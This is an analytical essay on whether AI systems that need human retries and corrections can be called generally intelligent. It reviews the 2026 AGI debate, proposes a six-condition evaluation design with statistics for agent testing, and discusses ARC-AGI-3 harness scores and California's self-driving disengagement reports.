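In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that AGI had already arrived (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They think the leading language models meet this definition because they hold ordinary conversations and perform at expert level on olympiad problems and doctoral-level questions.

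They also argue that critics ask too much. Erika Johnson, who wrote their university's account of the argument, reports that they don't think general intelligence requires perfection, since experts have gaps in their knowledge and people have false memories and biases. They think industry leaders demand perfect reliability for commercial reasons, although nobody demands it of a person. They don't think general intelligence requires fast learning either. In a passage quoted in the discussion at Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that a player who took ten years to master chess is as good as one who took a single year. Chollet would agree that the two play equally well, but not that they are equally intelligent.

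Chen and colleagues concede that language models don't form independent goals and that even coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. But they hold that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They imagine the Oracle of Delphi as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked, and they think it would be intelligent even though it never started anything itself.

The oracle example is less relevant to retries than it may seem, because the oracle has to wait for a question but doesn't need anyone to reject its first two answers. Chen and colleagues use "autonomy" here to mean forming goals and starting tasks. A system without it can still work from an instruction to a finished result without intervention. So even if intelligence doesn't require a system to set its own goals, it may still require the system to get things right without being corrected.

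The two kinds of autonomy are also harder to separate on long tasks. Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, suggests that general intelligence may require forming new goals in response to new situations, and thinks Chen and colleagues dismiss this too quickly. In the six-day research test, the agents had clear instructions but kept pursuing weak directions when they should have chosen new ones. A system that can't choose its own subgoals will probably need more corrections as tasks get longer.

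Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on individual tasks is not enough to establish general intelligence. They write that current systems "depend extensively on human scaffolding for task formulation, evaluation, and correction". The evidence differs for each part of this claim.

Nobody in the exchange denies that people formulate the tasks, but Chen and colleagues think this doesn't matter. Most employees also work on tasks someone else has set, though they could choose their own if they had to.

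How much an AI system depends on people to evaluate its work varies by field. Lean checked GPT-6 Astra's solutions to two Erdős problems, so no person had to judge them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had discounted earlier Erdős results as fast searching and recombining of known techniques. That may describe the method fairly, but a system can search without depending on anyone. Most other work has no equivalent of Lean, so a person still has to check the results.

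The need for correction can be measured and seems to be falling, though OpenAI's agents still completed only about a third of their longer research tasks without help. "Extensively" still seems a reasonable description of how much help agents need with long tasks, but that may change.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI, which they say included robustness and reliability. They cite Legg and Hutter, and *A Definition of AGI* by Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus. These sources support them more on breadth than on reliability. Legg and Hutter include reliability only through its effect on average reward. None of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* is reliability itself, though one includes avoiding made-up facts, and Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to reword questions to see whether a model still succeeds.

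### People also fail, retry and get corrected

Needing help does not rule out general intelligence, because by that standard no person would have it. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a referee found a gap in it, and Wiles needed another year and the help of Richard Taylor, a former student, to close it. Nobody took this as a sign that he lacked general intelligence. Students have teachers, programmers have colleagues who review their code, and a new employee may need weeks of correction.

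Some comparisons between people and models are unfair to models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people in experiments may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while a model has to answer with no examples. If the model then needs one correction to understand the question, it has received no more help than the people did. This is a good argument against requiring a system never to need help. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a related bias, in which researchers expect near-perfect accuracy from models while ignoring people's mistakes.

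But the comparison with people also counts against current systems. People usually remember a correction, whereas agents often lose it when the conversation ends. People also tend to know where they are weak. One commenter at Daily Nous expects that a philosophy professor could roughly predict which of her answers were wrong. The most accurate agent that Rabanser and colleagues tested could barely do this. A person who knows when to ask for help needs less supervision than an agent that makes the same number of mistakes without noticing them.

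Models can also make far more attempts than people. A reader at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) argues that a person with a model's memory, data and energy should do at least as well. The reader compares the current contest to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, measuring it against a bird and claiming to have achieved flight. Few people would get 250 attempts at a bug with an automatic test after each one, and we don't know how many more bugs they would fix with that many.

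In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci argues that human minds and language models are not directly comparable systems. That seems too strong for the question of help. We can count how often a person and a model each need correction on the same tasks, although the count can't show that the two work in the same way.

### If a system succeeded once, does it have the ability?

Someone who thinks help is irrelevant might say that GPT-5 must have had the ability to solve Aaronson's problem, since it did solve it, and that its early failures show only that it used this ability erratically. Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does with that ability on a particular occasion. This distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky.

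Performance can overstate or understate competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating without knowing the material, and a student who knows it but fails because of anxiety. Researchers readily suspect that a language model's good result hides a lack of competence, but they rarely consider that a bad result might hide real competence.

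A claim of hidden competence needs an explanation of what got in the way. The student's obstacle was anxiety, and a model's might be the answer format or an ambiguous instruction. GPT-5 completed more desktop tasks when the instructions were clarified, which suggests that it already had the ability and lacked only a clear statement of what each task required.

Help is therefore a reason to doubt the system's competence when it supplies part of the ability, as the programmer's explanation of the date function did, but not when it only removes an obstacle, such as a missing detail in the request.

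Success is good evidence of competence only if a system without it would probably have failed. Suppose we are undecided about whether a system has an ability, and it then succeeds within three attempts. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Task and help | Chance of success with the ability | Chance of success without it | Success multiplies the odds of ability by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with four options, told "wrong" after each miss | 100% | 75% | 1.3 |
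| Open-ended proof, told "wrong" after each miss | 80% | 0.1% | 800 |
| Open-ended proof, with hints that supply most of the steps | 95% | 60% | 1.6 |

When the only feedback is that an answer is wrong, eventual success on the four-option question is almost worthless as evidence, but success on the proof remains almost as strong evidence as before. When the feedback includes detailed hints, even success on the proof is weak evidence. This is the useful part of the Clever Hans argument, and it doesn't assume that the system has no ability.

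It is also unclear which ability a success reveals. For about a third of its test problems, a version of Codex wrote a correct program among a hundred samples but didn't rank it highest. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text, and its performance in how it responds to a prompt. By that standard, Codex may have had some competence at those problems, since it gave correct programs enough probability for one to turn up. But we normally expect someone who knows how to write a program to be able to tell when it works. If a person has to pick out the correct program, the system has shown only that it can produce one.

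Finally, one success shows at most one ability. A claim of general intelligence needs successes on many kinds of task, and if a person helped with all of them, combining the successes doesn't remove the doubts about each one.

### Who is generally intelligent, the system or the pair?

Some people would credit a success that followed a person's corrections to the person and the machine together, and that is often the most accurate description. Aaronson and GPT-5 found the function together, so it would be odd to credit only one of them.

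When a competent adult and a machine solve problems together, their success can't establish that the machine is generally intelligent, because the adult already is. A programmer with a pocket calculator can do a wide range of cognitive tasks, but nobody considers the calculator generally intelligent. Adding a test script or a memory file to the system doesn't cause this problem, because neither is generally intelligent.

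We also consider outside help when we judge people's intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, notes that it matters whether a human gave an answer without access to a phone. A student who passes an exam by texting a friend may be clever, but the exam result doesn't show it. If two mathematicians prove a theorem together, we usually believe both are intelligent because we also know what each has done elsewhere.

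A commenter at Leiter Reports doubts that "it" refers to a definite thing that could be intelligent. There may be no natural boundary between one conversation with GPT-5 and another, or between GPT-5 and the model before it. An evaluator can still measure help without a natural boundary, as long as they state what counts as part of the system.

A joint success isn't evidence that the machine lacks general intelligence either. The system might have found its own mistake an hour later without the programmer's correction. Because she corrected it, we couldn't observe what it would have done on its own.

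### Is reliability part of what intelligence means?

We use "can" in two ways. Someone who has run a mile in under four minutes once can run a four-minute mile, even if she fails on most days. But someone who lands a plane safely on one flight in five can't fly a plane. One success is enough to say that an AI system can prove an open conjecture, but we would say it can issue refunds only if it does so reliably.

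Marcus uses "intelligence" the way we talk about flying, and some philosophers would agree with him. A contributor to the discussion at Leiter Reports describes a common view that intelligent action displays skill, and that a skill is a disposition to succeed reliably and intentionally. An experienced painter and a child might make the same movements with a brush, but only the painter's movements display skill. On this view, a system that succeeds on its fifth try after four rejections may have produced the right result without having the skill. The contributor sees no barrier in principle to an AI system having such skills.

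A person could accept both Marcus's position and that of Chen and colleagues. They reject perfect reliability as a requirement, and Marcus asks only for reliability comparable to a human's. Whether current systems are that reliable has to be measured.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite one direct comparison, in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while models tended to give confident verdicts. People therefore signalled more often that they might be wrong, which is part of reliability and would affect how much correction a system needs. However, the comparison covers only one kind of judgement, and people's reliability also varies greatly between tasks.

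### A program that proves everything, and a calculator

Suppose a short program lists every possible string of symbols, starting with the shortest, and uses a proof assistant to check whether each one proves a given theorem. Every proof is a finite string, so the program will eventually prove any provable theorem, with no human help and no false proofs. If the theorem has no proof, the program runs forever.

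With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50^1000, or about 10^1699, strings of 1,000 symbols. A computer that checked a billion billion of them per second would need about 10^1681 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. But if retries are unlimited, this time doesn't count against the program, and its success rate on provable theorems is 100%.

With a different checker, the program will also find an answer to any problem outside mathematics whose answers a computer can verify. It eventually succeeds on a broad range of problems but has no intelligence, so eventual success under unlimited retries can't be enough for general intelligence. Legg and Hutter similarly write that trying a vast number of solutions "might not require much intelligence at all".

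Not every system that retries is searching blindly, because the number of retries matters only relative to the number of possibilities. The DeepSeek model described earlier fixed over half of its bugs within 250 attempts at each. Choosing one of 250 candidates takes about 8 bits of information, while picking one particular string of 1,000 symbols from a 50-symbol alphabet takes about 5,600. A blind search would need fewer bits than that, since many different repairs may fix the same bug. Even so, the model must have done nearly all of the narrowing before the tests ran.

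Reliability without breadth isn't enough for general intelligence either. A pocket calculator is more reliable at arithmetic than any person. It gives the right answer every time without correction, and it displays an error when someone divides by zero. But it can't do anything else, and Chen and colleagues use it as their example of something that lacks general intelligence despite superhuman ability.

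Maudlin thinks that breadth and reliability together are not enough for intelligence. He imagines a look-up table so large that it contains a suitable response to anything a person could type. The table would need no help and would never fail, yet he thinks only its programmers would be intelligent. The usual reply is that such a table could not fit in the visible universe. Maudlin considers this irrelevant, because he wants to show only that good output doesn't logically guarantee intelligence.

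He seems right about the logic. But the table's programmers gave it all of its help in advance by working out every answer before anyone asked a question, so a count of interventions after the handover would be zero. Chollet addresses this by counting built-in knowledge as well as later experience in his definition of intelligence, and by testing on tasks that the developers hadn't foreseen. A real system that handles many such tasks can't be relying on a table of prepared answers.

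### Which kinds of help count against which definition?

None of the definitions clearly excludes a system just because it waits for instructions, although Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat waiting as a shortcoming. Help given after the system receives the task matters more to whether it meets the definitions.

| Definition | A person says only "wrong" | A person explains the mistake | A person has to explain it again next time |
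|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Costs little if the agent learns quickly | Costs little if the agent learns quickly | Lowers the score |
| Chollet | A small cost | A larger cost | The largest cost |
| Marcus | Counts if people would need it less | Counts if people would need it less | Counts, since people usually remember |
| Morris and colleagues | Lowers the autonomy rating | Lowers the autonomy rating | Lowers the autonomy rating |
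| OpenAI's charter | Counts if frequent | Counts if frequent | Counts if frequent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | One test depends on it | Unclear | Lowers the memory score |
| Chen and colleagues | Probably doesn't count | Probably doesn't count if people need it too | Unclear, as they don't require fast learning |

The table's entries are inferences from the definitions, most of which weren't written with prompted retries in mind. An explanation that only clarifies the request should count less against a system than the table suggests, because it removes an obstacle without supplying any ability. The definitions differ most about bare rejection and agree most about repeated corrections, which nearly all of them count against a system.

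Some of the remaining disagreement is only about words. Suppose the billing agent fixes nine out of ten bugs alone, needs one explanation for the tenth, and never needs that explanation again. Two people who know this will expect the same behaviour next month, even if only one of them calls the agent generally intelligent. If they disagree about whether it will need the explanation again, they disagree about the agent itself, and can find out who is right by observing its later work.

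In the *Nature* exchange, the dispute over whether a system must set its own goals is mostly verbal, because both sides agree that current systems usually wait for a request. *Turing cycles* (2026), a response to Chen and colleagues, treats human-level intelligence as a mix of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. The disputes over how reliable systems are and how much correction they need are factual, and measurement can reduce them. Maudlin believes that a system must also work in the right way. The dispute over this is not purely verbal, but counting retries could not settle it.

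A dispute over what a word means can still have consequences if money or legal rights depend on it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Under that definition, a system could qualify even if people had to correct half of its work, as long as customers paid enough to cover the cost of the corrections.

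## What tests could separate the two?

Records of everyday work rarely show how much an AI system depends on help, because people step in when they choose to, and then nobody finds out what the system would have done without them. In a test, an evaluator can give the system the same task several times, with a different kind of help each time, and compare the results.

### Setting up the test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well an agent repairs billing software. She needs bugs that the agent can't have seen in training, so she plants new ones in unpublished code. For each bug she writes a check, such as a list of invoices that the repaired program must produce, and stores it where the agent can't read it.

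Before the first run, the tester writes down what counts as the system, how much time and money each run may use, when a run ends and what counts as a success. If she left these decisions until later, she could extend the budget for a run that looked promising or throw out one that went badly. A run that exceeds its budget counts as a failure.

The agent decides when it has finished and submits one result, or reports that it couldn't do the job. Recording these reports separately from wrong results shows whether the agent can detect its own failures. Suppose two agents each repair 80 of 100 bugs. One submits wrong repairs for all of the remaining 20. The other submits five wrong repairs and reports failure on 15, so 94% of what it submits is right.

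The evaluator runs each task several times from the same starting point to measure both pass^k and the average success rate. She also rewords the task, for example from "some customers got no February invoice" to "our February billing missed people". If results vary more between wordings than between repeats of one wording, the agent is sensitive to how people phrase the request.

### Six conditions

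She then runs every task under six conditions. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the system, so a correction in one run can't help in another. All six conditions have the same total budget, because otherwise a gain from retrying might come from extra computing time. The scores below are invented examples for two systems that both reach 90% when a person corrects them fully.

| Condition | What happens after a submission | System E | System F |
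|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Nothing, as the first submission is final | 80% | 20% |
| Automatic retries | The system's own checker can reject the work and start up to two more attempts | 85% | 22% |
| "Try again" regardless | The evaluator says "try again" twice, even after a right answer, and scores the third answer | 78% | 14% |
| True signal | The evaluator says whether the answer is right, and allows up to two retries if it isn't | 87% | 38% |
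| Substantive correction | The same, but the evaluator also explains what is wrong | 90% | 90% |
| False correction | The evaluator twice gives a plausible but wrong explanation, even after a right answer, and scores the third answer | 74% | 5% |

The evaluator has to say "try again" a fixed number of times. If she stopped once the answer was right, the system would benefit from her knowledge of the answer, as the horse Clever Hans did with his questioners.

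Each kind of help has its own effect, which the evaluator finds by subtracting one score from another:

| Difference | What it measures | System E | System F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic retries minus no help | What the system gains by checking its own work | +5 | +2 |
| "Try again" minus no help | The net effect of a challenge that carries no information | −2 | −6 |
| True signal minus "try again" | The value of knowing which answers are wrong | +9 | +24 |
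| Substantive correction minus true signal | The value of the explanation | +3 | +52 |
| False correction minus "try again" | The harm done by a wrong explanation | −4 | −9 |

The effects of the challenge, the signal and the explanation add up to the total gain from help, which is 10 points for E and 70 for F.

### What the two systems' scores mean

E and F both score 90% with full correction, but over 100 tasks a person would have to correct E on about 20 and F on about 80. The explanations account for at least 58% of these successes for F ((90 − 38)/90) and at least 3% for E.

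F seems to make better use of corrections, which fixed about 70 of its 80 failures, compared with 10 of E's 20. But the tasks E fails are probably harder, and F may simply accept whatever correction it is given. The results with false corrections support the second explanation. Assuming false corrections never turned a wrong answer into a right one, F kept only five of the 20 answers it had got right, while E kept 74 of 80.

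The scores can also help identify what to improve. E does almost as well with its own checker as with a perfect one (85% and 87%), so a better checker would hardly help it. F would gain 16 points from a perfect checker. If the evaluator could turn her knowledge of the right answers into a test suite, F could gain those points without a person's help.

The true signal tells the system that an answer is wrong, but it also lets the evaluator stop at a right one, and either effect could raise the score. To separate them, the evaluator can run three fresh attempts, each without access to the others, and count how often at least one is right. If the result matches the true-signal score, the system made no use of being told that its answers were wrong.

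The evaluator also needs rules for corrections, because different systems make different mistakes and she can't write every correction in advance. She can ask an expert to write them without knowing which system produced the work. The expert may name the fault but not say how to fix it. To check how much of the solution the corrections reveal, she can show a much weaker system the same failed attempts and corrections. If it also reaches 90%, most of the success came from the expert's corrections.

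Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues came closest to this test when they compared unaided desktop agents with agents that got a right-or-wrong signal or an explanation. They didn't include false corrections, prompts to "try again" after right answers, or follow-up problems, so we can't tell from their results whether an agent would have followed bad advice too.

They did use a good way of comparing conditions, which is to count the tasks that change. Let b be the number of tasks that an agent solves on every run only with help, and c the number that it solves on every run only without help. McNemar's test, a standard statistical method, calculates

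(b − c)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If help makes 20 tasks reliable and 6 unreliable, the value is 7.5, which is convincing. If it makes 50 reliable and 36 unreliable, the net gain is still 14 tasks, but the value is 2.3, which is below the threshold. Kimi K2.5 gained a net 50 tasks from the right-or-wrong signal and a net 100 from the explanation, both well beyond chance.

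### Follow-up problems and human volunteers

After each correction, the evaluator gives the system a related bug without help, and gives the same bug to a copy that never received the correction. Suppose the uncorrected copy of F repairs 20% of these bugs. If the corrected copy repairs 75%, the corrections have made F nearly as reliable as E. If it repairs 22%, F will need the same explanations again. The result depends on what F can store, so F should have the memory it would have in normal use.

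People can take the same test, with the same instructions, time limits and replies. If programmers who have never seen the code repair 60% of the bugs alone and 90% after corrections, E needs less help than they do and F needs more. This comparison is needed to apply Marcus's definition of general intelligence, which requires reliability comparable to a person's.

Volunteers remember the bugs they have worked on, so each person can attempt a given bug under only one condition. The evaluator therefore needs a separate group of volunteers for each condition.

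Comparing models with people may also show that the two share some faults that seem peculiar to machines. Models often repeat answers that someone has already rejected, but people do this too. In *H-ARC* (2024), a study in which volunteers had up to three attempts at visual puzzles, about 8% of the wrong second and third answers repeated an earlier one.

### How many runs are enough?

An agent with a 55% chance of success has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row, since 0.55^5 is 0.05. Five successes in five runs are therefore compatible with a true rate of only 55%, if the evaluator wants the usual 95% confidence. To show that the rate is at least r, she needs n successes without a failure, where r^n is no more than 0.05:

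| Rate to show | Successes needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 55% | 5 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If she allows one failure, she needs 473 runs to show 99% reliability. She has to choose the number in advance, because if she kept testing until the results looked good, she could get a good result by chance.

What 299 successes show depends on how the evaluator chose the tasks. If she draws 299 different bugs at random, she learns that the agent succeeds on at least 99% of such bugs on average, though it might still fail on one rare kind every time. If she runs the agent on one bug 299 times, she learns only about that bug.

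Ten runs of each of 30 bugs also make 300 runs, but they are less informative than single runs of 300 different bugs, because runs of the same task tend to agree. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs of a task. This is the same as the measure of uneven difficulty, which was roughly 0.5 for several real models. With m runs per task, the total number of runs divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the number of separate tasks, each run once, that would be equally informative about the average. Here that is 300/5.5, or about 55.

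Large differences take far fewer runs to detect. Twenty tasks are plenty to tell a system that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 20% of the time. But E gained only three points from explanations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, the evaluator would need about 1,800 tasks per condition if she used different tasks in each. If she used the same tasks in both, about 260 could be enough, provided that explanations never turn a success into a failure.

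### Two guesses at a puzzle

Some benchmarks already limit attempts. In the ARC-AGI puzzles, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet's original version allowed three tries. ARC-AGI-2 allows two and counts a puzzle as solved if either is right. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the benchmark, says it allows a second try because some puzzles are deliberately ambiguous and any puzzle might contain a mistake.

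The second guess therefore makes up for unclear questions, and it can at most double a score.

A limit on submissions doesn't limit searching, though, because a program can try thousands of rules on the example grids before it submits a guess. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry in a 2020 competition solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, while all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that ARC lets systems test solutions freely, whereas many real problems allow only one or a few tests. The objection is fair for work like issuing refunds but weaker for mathematics.

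The claim that "humans can solve 100%" of the puzzles means that somebody solved each one, which is closer to pass@k over a group of people than to one person's score. Chollet and colleagues kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved some part of it within two attempts. Across all the people and puzzles they tested, volunteers solved 66% of the grids they tried.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet suggested a test that would directly measure how much a system depends on feedback. The system would keep requesting new examples of a puzzle, answering each one and being told whether it was right, until it could answer reliably. Its score would be the amount of feedback it needed.

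This would suit the question well, but "reliably" needs a numerical definition. If the tester waits for five right answers in a row, a system that is right 60% of the time will reach that streak after about 30 examples on average without learning anything. A safer design would stop the feedback after the streak and then test the system on a fixed number of new examples.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

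ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small computer games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each level compares the number of actions a system takes, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h / a)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. A system that needs 100 actions where people need 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the foundation stops a system after five times the median number of human actions, by which point the level could earn only about 4%.

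This scheme scores only what a system does in the game. The system can reason, use tools and discard plans inside the model as often as its budget allows without affecting its score. The score therefore measures how much experience a system needs when nobody gives it hints.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and used an OpenAI feature to condense long conversations.

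The gap between the scores comes from what the tester counts as part of the system, not from human correction, since no person helped in either case. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. The Provider Adapter seems closer to how people took the test, because people had no notepad but could remember their earlier thoughts.

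OpenAI had complained about the harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With settings that retained its reasoning and condensed its conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The harness affected Astra's score more than how long it thought. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result.

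ARC Prize also ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness, and each headline score is the best of the six. This matters little for the Provider Adapter, where scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. With the Standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so the headline score depends heavily on which effort level is reported.

Astra's score of 99.9% is some evidence of reliability. Missing even the last level of one game would lower a system's score by more than 0.1 points, so Astra must have finished every level of all 55 games in the set. By the earlier formula, 55 successes without a failure show an average success rate of about 94.7% or more on such games, but they don't show that Astra would finish a particular game every time.

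At its highest reasoning effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is a demanding comparison because the human median excludes players who never finished the level. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the volunteers had the same information as the AI and one attempt at each game. Still, ARC Prize doesn't call Astra generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which real work often lacks.

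### Counting takeovers in self-driving cars

California has long measured the autonomy of self-driving cars by counting interventions. From 2014, companies testing these cars on its roads had to report every "disengagement", in which the safety driver took over because of a technical failure or another concern. People then treated the miles driven per takeover as a measure of quality.

The company Nuro averaged 2,044 miles per takeover in 2024 and 646 in 2025, which Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, presented as a sharp decline. The cars may have got worse, but the ratio could also have fallen because Nuro moved to harder streets or told its drivers to take over sooner.

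In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the California DMV, which collects the reports, warns against comparing companies this way. The reports also leave out cars that have moved beyond testing and operate under deployment permits. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) pointed out that companies haven't counted the same events.

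The companies themselves objected to the measure. Claims Journal (2020) quotes Kyle Vogt of Cruise, who called it a "myth" that takeovers show whether a car is ready for commercial use. He objected even though Cruise's miles per takeover had more than doubled the year before.

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report a takeover only if it responds to a failure that stops the car from driving reliably. They also report stranded cars and hard braking. The DMV's February proposal defined hard braking by speed and deceleration, which sensors can record without anyone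 judging whether the driver was right to worry.

Counts of interventions in AI agents' work have the same weakness, because they depend on how nervous or attentive the user is as well as on how much help the agent needs. But evaluators can test whether a software agent needed the help, which would be too dangerous with a car heading towards a pedestrian. When a person steps in, the evaluator can copy the agent and its files and let the copy continue without the help. If the copy fixes its own mistake an hour later, the intervention saved time but wasn't necessary.

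### Objections to such tests

Some tasks can't be done unless the agent asks a question, so a rule against interventions would reward it for guessing. The evaluator can prepare a list of facts about what the customer wants, have a scripted user reveal them only when the agent asks, and count these answers separately from corrections. Before the test begins, she should also ask several people what result each instruction calls for, and rewrite any instruction they disagree on.

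However, clarifying an instruction can give away the solution. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues clarified their instructions, they had to avoid adding details that would make the task trivial. A useful rule is that a clarification may describe the result but not the method.

A developer can also put human knowledge into a scaffold before the test starts. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that on a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a scaffold built by researchers, but on another game it scored 0% either way. The scaffold seems to have contained a strategy that suited some games. If a system needs no interventions during a test only because a person supplied the strategy in advance, its success isn't evidence of general ability.

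The evaluator can check for this by testing the scaffold on tasks its builders haven't seen. Jarmak also recommends removing a component and repeating the evaluation. A memory feature that helps with many kinds of unfamiliar tasks is a reasonable part of a general system, but a list of tips about one benchmark isn't. Someone who only wants to know whether an agent can send invoices unattended can skip this distinction and test the model with the scaffold she will use.

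Tests also leak into training data. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta while solving an earlier ARC puzzle presented as numbers. Those are ARC's colours, but the instructions mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. A developer can also train a model on millions of puzzles similar to the hidden ones without copying any of them, so a private test should differ in kind from the published examples.

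Reporting scores also leaks information about a hidden test. Chollet and colleagues estimate that competitors received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A score out of 100 carries at most 6.7 bits of information, but competitors could use thousands of scores to adjust their programs to those puzzles.

The six-condition test has a worse leak, because every substantive correction reveals something about the solution to the system. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer may receive the corrections too. The evaluator should therefore finish all the runs without help before sending any corrections, and never use a corrected task to test a later model.

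Success is hardest to test when experts disagree about what counts as success. A test suite can't measure whether a research paper is good, and Kirgis and colleagues had to rely on reviewers who knew that an AI had written the work. An evaluator can have several judges agree on criteria first, then assess the work without knowing who did it or under which condition. The person who writes the corrections shouldn't be a judge, since she may favour work that follows her advice.

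Fallible judges make differences look smaller. Suppose they accept 90% of good work and 20% of bad work. E's true success rate of 80% without help would appear as 76%, and F's 20% as 34%. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 42 because judging multiplies every difference by 0.7 (0.9 − 0.2). If the judges make the same kinds of mistake in every condition, the evaluator can still tell which help mattered. But she can't use these judges to certify very high reliability, because they would reject about a tenth of even a perfect system's work, and it would almost never get 299 acceptances in a row.
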